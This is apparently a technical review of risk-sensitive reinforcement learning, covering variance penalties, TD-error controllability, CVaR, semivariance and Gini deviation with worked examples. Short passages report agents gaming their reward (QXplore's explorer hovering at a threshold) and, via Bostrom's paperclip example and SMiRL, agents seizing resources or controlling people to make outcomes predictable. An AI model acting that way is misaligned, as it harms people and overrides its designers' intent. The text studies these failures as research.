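The journal version adds a frame-by-frame look at Ms. Pac-Man. In a sampled game, the penalized agent ate the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and it survived longer than the ordinary agent. Jain and colleagues interpret this as the agent understanding where the rewards vary. That reading is odd because they also say the penalty makes agents avoid states with variable rewards, and here the agent is heading for the pellets that cause the variation.

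### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Controllability treats a pleasant surprise and an unpleasant one of the same size alike. Mihatsch and Neuneier had already published a method that doesn't, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They change the learning rule itself, with a parameter κ (kappa) between −1 and 1:

- after a good surprise (δ > 0), the agent changes its estimate by α(1 − κ)δ;
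- after a bad surprise (δ < 0), it changes its estimate by α(1 + κ)δ.

This is ordinary TD learning when κ = 0. With κ = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size, so the estimate settles below the average.

For the wet square, where the robot slides one time in ten, the estimate v stops moving when the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.9 × (1 − κ) × (1 − v) = 0.1 × (1 + κ) × v

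For κ = 0.5 this gives v = 0.75 instead of 0.9. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 from the starting state, less than the detour's 0.729, so the robot takes the detour. It switches to the detour once κ exceeds about 0.36. The detour keeps its full value because it never produces a surprise.

An ordinary agent would learn the same value, 0.75, if the robot slid one time in four instead of one in ten. A later paper with the same title, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013), generalizes this result. It applies a utility function to the TD error and shows that this transforms the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. With suitable utility functions, the agents reproduce known patterns in human choices, including different attitudes to gains and losses.

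Mihatsch and Neuneier prove that their rule converges when the agent keeps its values in a table, though more slowly as κ approaches 1 or −1. As κ approaches 1, the policy approaches the one with the best worst-case outcome. They tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but can drop suddenly, with drops more likely at higher prices. At each step the agent holds either the stock or cash. From a starting point where a crash was likely, they simulated 10,000 investment histories each for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent had fewer losses at 0.2 and 0.4 than at 0, while the distribution of its gains hardly changed. At 0.9 it bought the stock in only five of the possible situations, and the worst-case policy never bought it, since the price can always fall.

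The rule has a theoretical gap, which Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, set out to close. The values it learns don't correspond to exponential utility, the classical way to express aversion to risk. They replace the two fixed weights with one that changes smoothly with the size of the surprise:

V ← V + 2α · δ / (1 + exp(−βδ))

If β is negative, the factor multiplying αδ is near 2 for large negative errors, near 1 for small errors, and near 0 for large positive errors. When the agent's learning targets are normally distributed, the estimate settles at their mean plus β/2 times their variance, so a negative β acts as a variance penalty with ψ = −β/2. This equivalence fails for other distributions, although a lower β still gives a lower estimate.

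Delétang and colleagues tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step in water. On half the steps, wind blows the agent one square in a random direction. They trained agents with five values of β from −0.8 to 0.8 and ran 1,000 episodes with each. Agents with lower β spent steadily less time in the water. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return, and the most cautious one took the longest way around and sometimes never reached the goal. Unlike the slippery patches, the water does damage, and the cautious agents suffered less of it. The test also suits the method, because the damage lowers the reward and the wind makes the damage unpredictable.

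### What the error contains

A large TD error can have at least three causes, and only one of them is randomness in the environment.

Gehring and Precup acknowledge that controllability reflects poorly learned values as well as noise. They see this as useful because it leads the agent to try stable or well-learned actions first. But if the estimates of C start at zero, as value estimates often do, an action the agent has never tried counts as perfectly controllable.

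The third cause is how the agent represents its values. Large tasks have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a function approximator, such as a neural network, that shares parameters among many states. Suppose two states worth 10 and 0 look identical to the agent, and it visits them equally often. It learns a value of 5 for both and is off by 5 every time, however long it trains and even if nothing in the environment is random.

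In an experiment by Gehring and Precup, an agent can take either of two paths to a goal. The paths have the same number of steps, and there is no randomness in the moves or rewards. Many of the states look alike to the agent, but one path includes a state it can recognize. The controllability bonus made the agent settle on that path sooner, even though the other path was no more dangerous.

Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, found a way to separate environmental noise from the agent's own uncertainty. They train several value functions and compute the TD error of each on the same transition, with the same reward and next state. They use the spread of those errors as the signal of the agent's uncertainty. If a random reward is 11 below average and every value function has a TD error of −11, the spread is zero, because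 the errors are identical and the surprise was pure chance. If the errors are +3, 0 and −3, the average is zero but the spread is 3, because the functions assign different values to the states.

The limits of the approximator are harder to remove. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that common ways of estimating uncertainty about values are biased when the agent has to distinguish more situations than the last layer of its network has capacity for. Using TD errors reduces the problem because a mistake shared by the current and next values largely cancels. With γ = 0.99, a shared overestimate of 10 shifts the TD error by only 0.1.

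Even separating the three perfectly would not measure harm, as two cases show. In both, the agent's value estimates are correct and its next state is not random. In the first, the agent moves out of Gehring and Precup's slippery patch and receives a reward drawn uniformly from −12 to 10. It predicts the average, −1, so its error is uniform between −11 and 11, and the mean absolute error is 5.5. In the second, the agent falls into a pit that always gives a reward of −1,000 and ends the episode. It predicts −1,000, so the error is 0.

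| | Expected reward | Mean absolute TD error | Mihatsch and Neuneier's value at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery patch | −1 | 5.5 | −3.95 |
| Pit | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Judged by controllability, the pit is the safest place and the patch is one to avoid, although the pit produces large errors at first. If the pit's value starts at 0 and the agent learns with α = 0.1 and α′ = 0.01, its running average of the error rises to about 78 after 25 falls into the pit. After 300 falls the average is below 5.5, and the pit looks more controllable than the patch.

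The agent still avoids the pit because Q includes the penalty, but controllability contributes nothing to that decision, and weighting it heavily can make other decisions worse. At ω = 50, a patch move scores −1 − 50 × 5.5 = −276, so the agent would choose a certain loss of 200 instead. (The helicopter task has a different reward scale, so a weight of 50 would have a different effect there.) Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule keeps the full penalty for the pit because it builds caution into the value itself, but it also lowers the value of the harmless patch by almost three points. If the designer left the pit's damage out of the reward, neither method would account for it.

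Gehring and Precup call the exploration problem moot in environments without randomness, because trying each action once in each state is enough to learn from. That is fair if the aim is to learn accurate values, but some actions are too dangerous to try even once.

### Seeking large errors on purpose

*Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) uses the TD error in the opposite way, rewarding an agent for seeking large errors instead of avoiding them. Its method, QXplore, trains two value functions together. The first learns to collect the task's reward. The second gets a reward equal to the absolute TD error of the first, so it learns to favour actions that lead to places where the first predicts badly. The two share their experience, so the first also learns from the badly predicted transitions that the second finds.

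In one test of QXplore, a simulated running robot gets no reward until it has moved five units forward. QXplore reached an average reward of 300, which none of three earlier exploration methods had reached in published results. In a harder variant, the robot gets 0 for staying near the start, −1 per step for leaving, and 100 per step once it is five units ahead. QXplore did far better on this variant than a method that looks for unfamiliar states, because the penalties caused errors, which attracted the agent. An agent with a strong preference for small errors would have good reason to stay at the start, where it can predict its reward of 0 perfectly.

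Late in training, after the exploring policy had learned to get a high reward, it began to stop just short of the threshold or jump back and forth across it. It earned less that way but produced larger errors.

Gehring and Precup sped up learning by avoiding large temporal-difference errors, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues did so by seeking them. One mistake ends the helicopter's flight, but the running robot loses only a point or so per step and can turn around. Simmons-Edler and colleagues contrast their "risky" exploration with Gehring and Precup's "safe" kind, and warn that, without further constraints, their method may not suit tasks where failures have real consequences. A designer has to know how bad the failures are before deciding whether the agent should avoid large errors or seek them, and can't learn this from the errors.

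## Policies with low variance that cause harm

A policy with no variance can still do damage. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki trained an agent to control a tank that feeds a distillation column. Liquid flows into the tank at random rates, and the agent sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps. The column works best when it receives 0.8 units per step, so the reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. A tank level outside the range 0.25 to 0.75 counts as an error state, but the reward does not depend on the level.

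An outflow of 0.8 at every step gives a return of 0 in every episode. No policy has a higher return, because the reward is never positive. The variance of the return is also 0, so the constant outflow has the best possible mean-variance score for any ψ. Once the agent has learned the correct values, its TD errors are 0 too, which makes the policy perfectly controllable.

Meanwhile the tank fills. The following estimate of the danger uses the inflow figures that Geibel and Wysotzki list, but is not their own. Over the first four steps, the average inflows are 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5. Each unit of inflow beyond the outflow raises the level by 0.1, so the average level climbs from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6, 0.67 and then 0.74, just under the limit. The inflow at each step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between inflows is 0.95 for neighboring steps and still 0.85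 for steps three apart, so unusually high or low inflow tends to persist. The variance of the four-step total is therefore 15 × 0.05² = 0.0375, and the standard deviation of the level is 0.1 × √0.0375, or about 0.019. The limit is only about half a standard deviation above the average level, which gives roughly a 30% chance of an overflow.

The inflow later drops to 0.2 per step. By the fourteenth step the average level has fallen to 0.32, and the level is below the lower limit in about 13% of episodes.

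A constant outflow moves all of the variation in the inflow into the tank's level, which doesn't affect the reward. Safer controllers let some of the variation through to the column. Geibel and Wysotzki's own method, which limits the risk of reaching an error state, learned controllers that adjust the outflow to the current level. With a permitted risk of 20%, the squared deviations from 0.8 added up to 0.0076 per episode, averaged over ten training runs. With a permitted risk of 10%, they added up to 0.020, a typical error of about 0.035 in the outflow. Deviations this small are worth accepting to avoid most of the overflows, but they still make these controllers worse than the constant outflow on both mean and variance.

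Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's learning rule with several values of κ, which sets the extra weight on outcomes that are worse than expected. The result didn't depend on κ. The agent learned to keep the outflow constant, and the best and worst returns of that policy are both 0, so no outcome was worse than expected.

A designer could fix this by adding a penalty for leaving the permitted range. Geibel and Wysotzki agree that a large negative reward will generally keep an agent out of error states, but they say the designer still won't know how likely an error is. It also seems morally inappropriate to them to include the harm from an explosion in a chemical plant's return, which corresponds to its yield, when human lives are at stake.

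### Heading straight for the error states

The tank's reward does not depend on the harm at all. In Geibel and Wysotzki's other experiment, the grid, the reward is 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else. An agent that enters an error state can no longer reach a goal, so harm does affect the return, but only a little. The grid is six squares by six, and the agent slips in an unintended direction on 21% of its moves. The left column and the bottom row are error states. One goal is next to them and the other is in the far corner, and γ is 0.9.

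Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. The first policy nearly always gets a return of 0, so its returns vary little. Comparing worst cases doesn't rule out the first policy either, since the worst return is 0 under every policy.

Avoiding the danger again reduced the average value only slightly. The policy with the lowest error-state risk had an average value of 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the policy with the highest value. The higher-value policy exceeded the 13% risk limit from two of the 25 squares outside the danger zone.

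The delivery robot on the wet floor also has a harmful policy with no variance. Driving east and then south takes it straight down the stairwell, so the return is 0 every time. The dry detour has no variance either, so only the mean return distinguishes the two policies, and a variance penalty can outweigh a difference in means.

### When certain failure scores best

Suppose that a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that a policy succeeds with probability q. Its mean return is q and its variance is q(1 − q), so the mean-variance objective is

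J = q − ψq(1 − q) = q[1 − ψ(1 − q)]

A policy that always fails scores 0. The score of the other policy is negative, and therefore worse than certain failure, whenever

q < 1 − 1/ψ

With ψ = 5 the threshold is 80%. An agent with that penalty would rather fail every time than succeed 79% of the time.

| Chance of success | Variance | Score with ψ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.60 |
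| 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score is lowest at a success rate of 40%, so a policy that starts at 30% scores higher if it succeeds slightly less often. Methods such as VPAC, which change the policy in small steps, can therefore reduce its success rate to 0%.

The same thing happens when the reward function penalizes harm. If the reward is 0 for success and −1 for an accident, every return is 1 lower than before, so every mean falls by 1 and the variances stay the same. With ψ = 5, the agent prefers a certain accident to a 21% chance of one.

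On the wet floor, the shortcut scores 0.81 − 0.0729ψ, which is negative once ψ exceeds about 11.1. If somebody blocks the detour, a robot with a ψ above that value will refuse to cross the wet square. But standing still and driving down the stairs both score 0, so the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer standing still.

### Doing better and scoring worse

A policy that sometimes succeeds never does worse than one that always fails, and it does better whenever it succeeds. A measure that ranks the first policy lower violates monotonicity, which requires an option to rank at least as high as another if its result is at least as good in every possible case.

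The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch attacked mean-variance analysis along these lines in 1969. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates his argument with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal chance, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 225. Ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal chance, so its mean is 20 and its variance is 625. If a ticket's score is its mean minus ψ times its variance, both tickets score 4.375 when ψ = 0.025, and A scores higher for any larger ψ. Yet B has the same chance of winning as A and the same possible loss, and its prize is larger by 20.

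Borch gave formulas for building such a pair of lotteries from any two combinations of mean and variance that someone claims to find equally good. He kept teaching mean-variance analysis but warned students that it "must not be taken seriously". Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, call mean-variance preferences "not economically meaningful" in the region where monotonicity fails.

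*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) applies the problem to robots, using costs instead of payoffs. Two controllers face four equally likely disturbances, and the robot's objective is to minimize mean cost plus variance.

| | Cost in case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Second controller | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.44 |

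The robot picks the second controller, which costs more in case 1 and the same in the others. Raising the cost of the best case brought the costs closer together. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the damage. If the agency set deposits by mean plus variance, it would require a larger deposit from the owner of the robot with lower costs.

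Maccheroni and colleagues' repair changes the objective only where it breaks monotonicity. It treats every return above a cutoff as equal to the cutoff, and chooses the cutoff that gives the highest score. With ψ = 5 and a 50% chance of success, the cutoff is 0.2. The policy's return then counts as either 0.2 or 0, which has a mean of 0.1, a variance of 0.01 and a score of 0.05. This is higher than the score of 0 for certain failure, whereas the original objective gave the policy −0.75.

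The cutoff can also produce ties between clearly unequal options. In *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare two prospects, each with four equally likely outcomes. One pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. With ψ = 1, the plain mean-variance objective ranks the first higher. The repaired objective cuts both off at 2.5 and scores them equally. Wang, Chen and colleagues rank the second higher by giving every gain a minimum weight, however high the return already is.

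### Steadying whatever varies

Restoring monotonicity makes the agent rank returns sensibly, but it doesn't restrict how the agent obtains a steady return. Suppose the delivery robot's return varies because people keep walking across its path. It can take an emptier corridor or shut a door to keep people out of its way. Both lower the variance, and unless the reward accounts for the inconvenience to people, nothing in the objective favors taking the emptier corridor.

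Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an agent with a seemingly modest goal could turn most of the available resources into infrastructure, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent has apparently made ten, it can always become a little more certain that there really are ten, and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

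Bostrom's agent maximizes the probability of reaching its goal and has no variance penalty. Adding one would strengthen its incentive to raise that probability. In the success-or-failure task, raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the mean. It also lowers the variance by about 0.0089, which adds another 0.0445 to the objective when ψ = 5. The agent would give up about six times as much reward for the same increase in q.

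This thought experiment involves a very capable agent, and its outcome depends on how the designer sets the goal. If the goal includes a penalty for each check, the agent stops when another check would reduce its doubt too little to justify the penalty. An agent that can only count paperclips on a table also can't do much damage by recounting them.

Experiments show that agents learn to control their surroundings when they are rewarded for making those surroundings predictable. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents with no other reward. During each episode, the agent fits a simple statistical model to the states it has seen so far, and its reward for a new state is the log of that state's probability under the model. Familiar states therefore earn a higher reward. Maximizing this reward reduces the entropy of the states, a measure of how spread out they are, and not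 the variance of the return.

The agents behaved quite differently from one that merely looks for a quiet place:

- In Tetris, where new blocks keep arriving, the agent learned to clear rows. It played nearly perfectly, on a par with an agent trained to avoid losing.
- In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs, and Berseth and colleagues report that it also learned to shoot enemies.
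- A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff braced itself against the ground and stopped at the edge. Another stayed on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects hit it.
- In a maze with pursuers, the agent put up with more surprise early on while it searched for the door to a safe room. It needed an added exploration bonus to find this strategy.

In all these tasks, the surprising events are also the ones a player or robot should avoid, so the results are good evidence that seeking predictability can prevent harm. They also show that an agent may do this by acting on the source of the disturbance. The paper includes a drawing of a robot building a shelter against the weather, but no agent in the experiments built one.

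How an agent deals with moving things depends on what it has to make predictable. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) placed agents in a world with an empty room and a room with two moving particles. Each agent saw only its immediate surroundings and could stop a particle by tagging it. An agent that minimized surprise in what it could see often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for information found the particles and watched them. The paper's own agent, which had to keep its beliefs about the whole world steady over time, including the parts it couldn't currently see, looked for the particles and stopped them.

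Stopping a particle from moving is harmless, but the same paper also explains the idea with a picture in which the agent fences in a goat so that it always knows where the goat is. This too is only an illustration, but it shows that the objective doesn't distinguish between particles and animals.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, come closest to the case of people. Their agent repeatedly meets a partner who may change strategy between meetings. The agent learns to infer the strategy and receives a reward with two parts:

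total reward = (1 − β) × task reward − β × change in the partner's strategy

In one task, a fast car has to overtake a slower one while both avoid an obstacle in the middle lane. If the fast car moves to the left lane early enough, the other driver moves right the next time they meet. Otherwise, the other driver tries to cut it off by moving into the lane the fast car used last time. The agent learned to move left early, which influenced the other driver to keep moving right and made the road safer for both. It was the only method tested that avoided all collisions.

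With β = 1, the agent's only objective was stability. In a task where a partner tells the agent which landmark to go to, the agent kept the partner's way of communicating stable but made no effort to reach the landmark. Wang, Shih and colleagues argue that stabilizing shouldn't hurt long-run performance if the partner has a stable strategy that suits the agent at least as well as any other. This condition doesn't require the strategy to suit the partner. All the partners were simulated and followed fixed rules, and the paper leaves experiments with humans to future work.

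A milder version appears in energy management. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) studies controllers that influence energy demand through prices. It added the SMiRL reward to the usual one with a weight of about 0.12, and energy use in the simulation became more consistent. Consistent demand is useful to a grid operator, but whether it is good for customers depends on what they gave up for it, which a measure of consistency doesn't capture.

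None of these experiments used a penalty on the variance of the return. The frozen cells in the VPAC experiments couldn't have revealed this kind of behavior, because the agent had no action that turned off the noise and could only go around the cells. The evidence so far shows that agents will control what varies if that earns them reward. It is still an inference that a variance penalty would lead them to control people harmfully.

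### What a small penalty can fix

Penalizing variance is easiest to defend when the designer has included all harm in the reward at its full severity and keeps ψ small. The choice of policy then depends mostly on expected return. In the tank task, suppose an overflow reduces the return by 1. The expected return of the constant outflow drops from 0 to about −0.3, while a controller with a 10% risk of leaving the permitted range gets about −0.12. The agent would choose the safer controller even with ψ = 0.

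Wang, Chen and colleagues restate a result of Maccheroni and colleagues that shows how small ψ has to be. The mean-variance objective respects monotonicity among policies whose returns never exceed their own mean by more than 1/(2ψ). With ψ = 5 the limit is 0.1, so a policy whose return is 1 on success and 0 on failure meets this condition only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. With ψ = 0.5 the limit is 1, and every policy with returns between 0 and 1 meets it.

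A designer who knows the range between the highest and lowest possible return can therefore avoid these failures by keeping ψ at or below 1/(2 × range). The variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range, so the penalty lowers a score by at most an eighth of the range. This can change the ranking of policies with similar means, but not of policies whose means differ greatly. VPAC's setting in the four-room grid nearly meets the condition for a trained agent. With ψ = 0.015, the margin is 33, about three standard deviations above the mean return of the short noisy path.

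Johnstone and Lindley describe a similar defense that Baron made in reply to Borch in 1977. Judging lotteries by mean and variance alone amounts to having a quadratic utility function, under which extra money is worth less and less and eventually has negative value. Borch's examples always include a payoff large enough for extra money to have negative value. If no option can pay that much, the paradox disappears. Johnstone and Lindley accept this but add that the limit has to apply to every possible payoff, not just the average. They also note that it rules out the high payoffs a decision-maker may care about most.

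Mean-variance rankings can also be consistent if all returns follow bell curves, but the returns of an agent that can have an accident usually don't. They may follow one bell curve when all goes well and another with a much lower mean after an accident, and the mixture of the two is not a bell curve.

The two halves of the defense also conflict, because giving a serious accident its full penalty widens the range of returns, which requires a smaller ψ. If an accident carries a penalty of 1,000 and everything else is negligible, ψ should be at most 0.0005. VPAC's 0.015 is 30 times that limit. At that setting, a certain accident scores −1,000. A 10% chance of one has a mean of −100 and a variance of 90,000, so it scores −100 − 0.015 × 90,000 = −1,450, and the agent prefers the certain accident. A designer can cause this by raising the accident penalty to make the agent safer while leaving ψ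 unchanged.

If the reward leaves out the harm, lowering ψ doesn't help, because the constant outflow is the best policy in the original tank task for every ψ, including 0. The same is true of a robot that shuts doors on people when its reward doesn't penalize doing so. A rare disaster and frequent smaller losses can also have the same variance, and no choice of ψ fixes this.

Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimizing surprise might reduce the damage from a badly specified reward, because unusual behavior probably departs from what the designer wanted. This could work in the tank, where an agent that tried to keep the level predictable would let the outflow vary, as the safer controllers do. But Berseth and colleagues also note that such an agent's behavior depends strongly on what it observes. An agent that observed only the outflow would keep it at 0.8 and let the tank overflow, so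 the designer has to know beforehand that the danger comes from the level.

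## Rare disasters, unexpected gains and risk measures that replace variance

Variance can be a misleading measure of risk even when the reward records every kind of damage. In their survey, García and Fernández object that variance can understate risk because it ignores fat tails, the very unlikely but very severe outcomes at the ends of a distribution. They also object that it penalizes gains as heavily as losses.

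Suppose a designer has to choose between two policies:

- **Policy X** returns 40 or 60 with equal chance. Its mean is 50 and its variance is 100.
- **Policy Y** returns 50.09 in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000 and −849.91 in the other one. Its mean is also 50, and its variance is about 81.

Y has the lower variance, so a mean-variance agent picks it for any positive ψ. The disaster lies about 900 below the mean, which gives a squared deviation of about 810,000, but it has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so it adds about 81 to the variance. X never returns less than 40, but its return differs from its mean by 10 in every episode, so its variance is 100.

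Flipping Y's returns around their mean gives a policy that returns 49.91 almost every time and 949.91 once in 10,000 episodes. Its variance is also 81, so a variance penalty is the same for a windfall of 900 as for a loss of 900.

### Semivariance and exponential utility

Semivariance is the same average as variance, except that returns above the mean count as zero:

SV(R) = E[(R − E[R])² if R < E[R], otherwise 0]

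Semivariance is 50 for X, 81 for Y and less than 0.01 for the flipped policy, so it separates windfalls from losses and ranks X ahead of Y. That ranking is fragile, though. If the disaster happened once in 20,000 episodes, Y's semivariance would be about 40.5 and Y would again rank ahead of X.

To reduce semivariance, the agent runs a batch of episodes and makes those with returns below the mean less likely, in proportion to the squared shortfall. Changing the policy also moves the mean, so the agent needs a separate batch to correct for that. Semivariance shares two problems with variance because it also squares deviations. The first is that the penalty weight depends on the units of the reward, which can be fixed by using the square root of the semivariance, called the semideviation. The second is that a heavy penalty can make a policy that always fails score best. With a weight of 5 on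 the semivariance, a policy that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise scores −0.125, while one that always earns 0 scores 0.

Exponential utility puts the return through an exponential function before averaging:

U(R) = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

García and Fernández's definition makes a positive β cautious, but their formula makes a negative β cautious. Here a negative β means caution, as in the learning rule of Delétang and colleagues. For small β, the formula expands to

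U(R) = E[R] + (β/2) · Var(R) + (β²/6) · E[(R − E[R])³] + …

The first two terms are the mean-variance objective with ψ = −β/2. The third term contains a cube, which keeps its sign, so a disaster lowers the score and a windfall raises it. With β = −0.0005, the variance term dominates, and X scores 49.975 and Y scores 49.976. With β = −0.01, X scores 49.5 and Y scores −9.3. García and Fernández write that all methods of this type associate risk with variance, but this is accurate only when β is close to zero.

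Exponential utility also respects monotonicity, since raising the return in any outcome can only raise the score. But it is awkward to learn with because discounting shrinks later rewards, which has the same effect as shrinking β. With γ = 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away are weighted at 37% of their size, so the best policy becomes less cautious over the episode and depends on the time as well as the state. García and Fernández report that few reinforcement learning methods had used exponential utility by 2015, with Borkar's variant of Q-learning as a notable exception.

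### From the worst return to the worst few percent

The worst-case criterion ignores probabilities and maximizes the lowest possible return, which is 40 for X and −849.91 for Y. García and Fernández illustrate it with an example by Heger. Excluding a later reward that both policies collect, one policy returns 310 every time, while the other averages 311 but can return as little as 44. The worst-case criterion chooses the first policy, which avoids the possible return of 44 but lowers the average return by 1.

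Heger's algorithm learns such values with a simple change to Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of each action:

Q(s, a) ← min[Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The estimate can only fall, so a single disaster lowers it for good, which tends to make the agent too pessimistic.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the mean and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Equivalently, a designer can imagine an opponent who makes bad outcomes more likely but can multiply each probability by at most 1/α. With α = 1%, the opponent can raise the probability of Y's disaster from 0.01% to 1%, which gives

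0.99 × 50.09 − 0.01 × 849.91 = 41.1

The CVaR of X is 40, so Y still looks better. With α = 0.1%, the opponent can raise the probability to 10%, which lowers the CVaR of Y to −39.9 and makes X look far better.

The two policies tie at about α = 0.9%, so the designer's choice of α determines which one the agent follows. Designers often have little basis for that choice. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, point out that navigation methods typically train with a fixed or random α and then adjust it during use, by hand or from a sensor signal. Their method trains the agent on many weightings of good and bad outcomes and then optimizes for the least favorable one.

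Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the tail, rather than the average within it. For Y it is 50.09 at both 1% and 0.1%, and it would be the same if the disaster lowered the return by a million. Constraining VaR therefore limits how often bad outcomes happen but not how bad they are. That can be enough when all violations are about equally bad. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses VaR to cap the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds a limit, and its method stayed within the cap more reliably than the alternatives on three benchmarks.

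### How an agent optimizes CVaR

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) showed how to improve CVaR from sampled episodes. The agent runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and makes the worst of those less likely. It learns nothing from the other episodes, including the successful ones.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap, much like the cutoff that Maccheroni and colleagues used to repair mean-variance preferences. The paper proves that maximizing the average capped return also maximizes CVaR, provided the cap equals the VaR of the best policy. For α = 0.1%, X is the better of the two policies, so the cap is its VaR, 40. The capped average is then 40 for X and 39.91 for Y, which ranks them correctly. In practice the best policy's VaR is unknown, so the agent estimates the cap from its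 recent episodes.

As with variance, the best action under CVaR can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Applying CVaR separately at every step avoids this, but the caution then compounds. If an agent considers the worst 10% at each of two steps, it judges the policy by combinations of bad luck that occur in only 1% of episodes. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead add a running total of rewards to the state. Earlier versions of this idea gave the agent a learning signal only at the end of an episode, while theirs gives one at every step. A single training run yields a policy for every α.

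Other shortcuts for optimizing CVaR are less reliable. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines why methods that track a current risk level instead of the running total can miss the best policy. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns, not just the mean. Muni and colleagues cite a result that several such methods, when used for CVaR, optimize neither the CVaR of whole episodes nor the step-by-step version.

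### Gini deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, proposed replacing variance with Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between the returns of two independent episodes:

GD(R) = ½ · E[|R₁ − R₂|]

The Gini deviation uses the distance between returns instead of its square, so it has the same units as the mean and grows in proportion to the rewards. To optimize it, Luo and colleagues sort the returns in a batch and weight them by rank, from −1 for the lowest to +1 for the highest. The average of the weighted returns gives the Gini deviation.

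They also criticize the common practice of replacing the variance of the return with the variance of the reward at each step. In their maze, a safe path always gives the same return. Raising the reward at the goal from 10 to 20 leaves the variance of that return at zero but raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36. A penalty on per-step variance can therefore discourage the agent from reaching the goal.

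But Gini deviation resolves neither of García and Fernández's objections. It still penalizes gains as much as losses, since Y and its flipped version have the same Gini deviation. It also gives rare disasters less weight than variance does, because it doesn't square the differences between returns. The Gini deviation is 5 for X and 0.09 for Y. With a penalty weight of 1, the score is the mean minus the Gini deviation, which equals the average return of the worse of two episodes. When disasters happen once in 10,000 episodes, the worse of two is almost never a disaster, so Y scores 49.91 and X scores 45.

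*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures of spread. In a maze where each move gives a reward of −1, the researchers made the reward on one square random with the same mean. Agents with a variance or semivariance penalty were hard to train because the squared returns made their updates unstable. Agents trained with Gini deviation, semideviation, the average distance from the mean, or the mean minus CVaR learned to go around the square. A range between two quantiles worked less well when the researchers put outliers beyond those quantiles, where the measure doesn't capture them.

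The same four measures did best in a spacecraft-landing game. Luo, Pan and colleagues added a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 to every landing on the right half of the ground. Agents trained with these measures landed on the left more than 80% of the time. As with the frozen cells, the noise didn't lower the average reward, so these experiments don't show which penalties prevent damage.

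### What coherence requires

The usual standard for a risk measure is coherence, which Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999. Luo, Pan and colleagues state its conditions for losses. For a score where higher is better, they become:

- **Monotonicity:** the condition that mean-variance objectives can violate, as Borch's lottery tickets show.
- **Translation:** adding a certain reward of 5 raises the score by 5.
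- **Homogeneity:** doubling every return doubles the score.
- **Superadditivity:** the score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so pooling risks never counts as making them worse.

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose two robots follow Y independently and the designer uses VaR at 0.015%. Each robot has a disaster in 0.01% of episodes, which is below the threshold, so VaR ignores the disasters and each robot scores 50.09. Together they have at least one disaster in about 0.02% of episodes, which is above the threshold, so their joint score is −799.82. An owner could therefore keep the risk out of the scores by assessing each robot separately.

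| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y | Ranked safer | Coherent as a score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 81 | Y | No |
| Semivariance | 50 | 81 | X | No |
| Gini deviation | 5 | 0.09 | Y | Yes, subtracted from the mean with a weight up to 1 |
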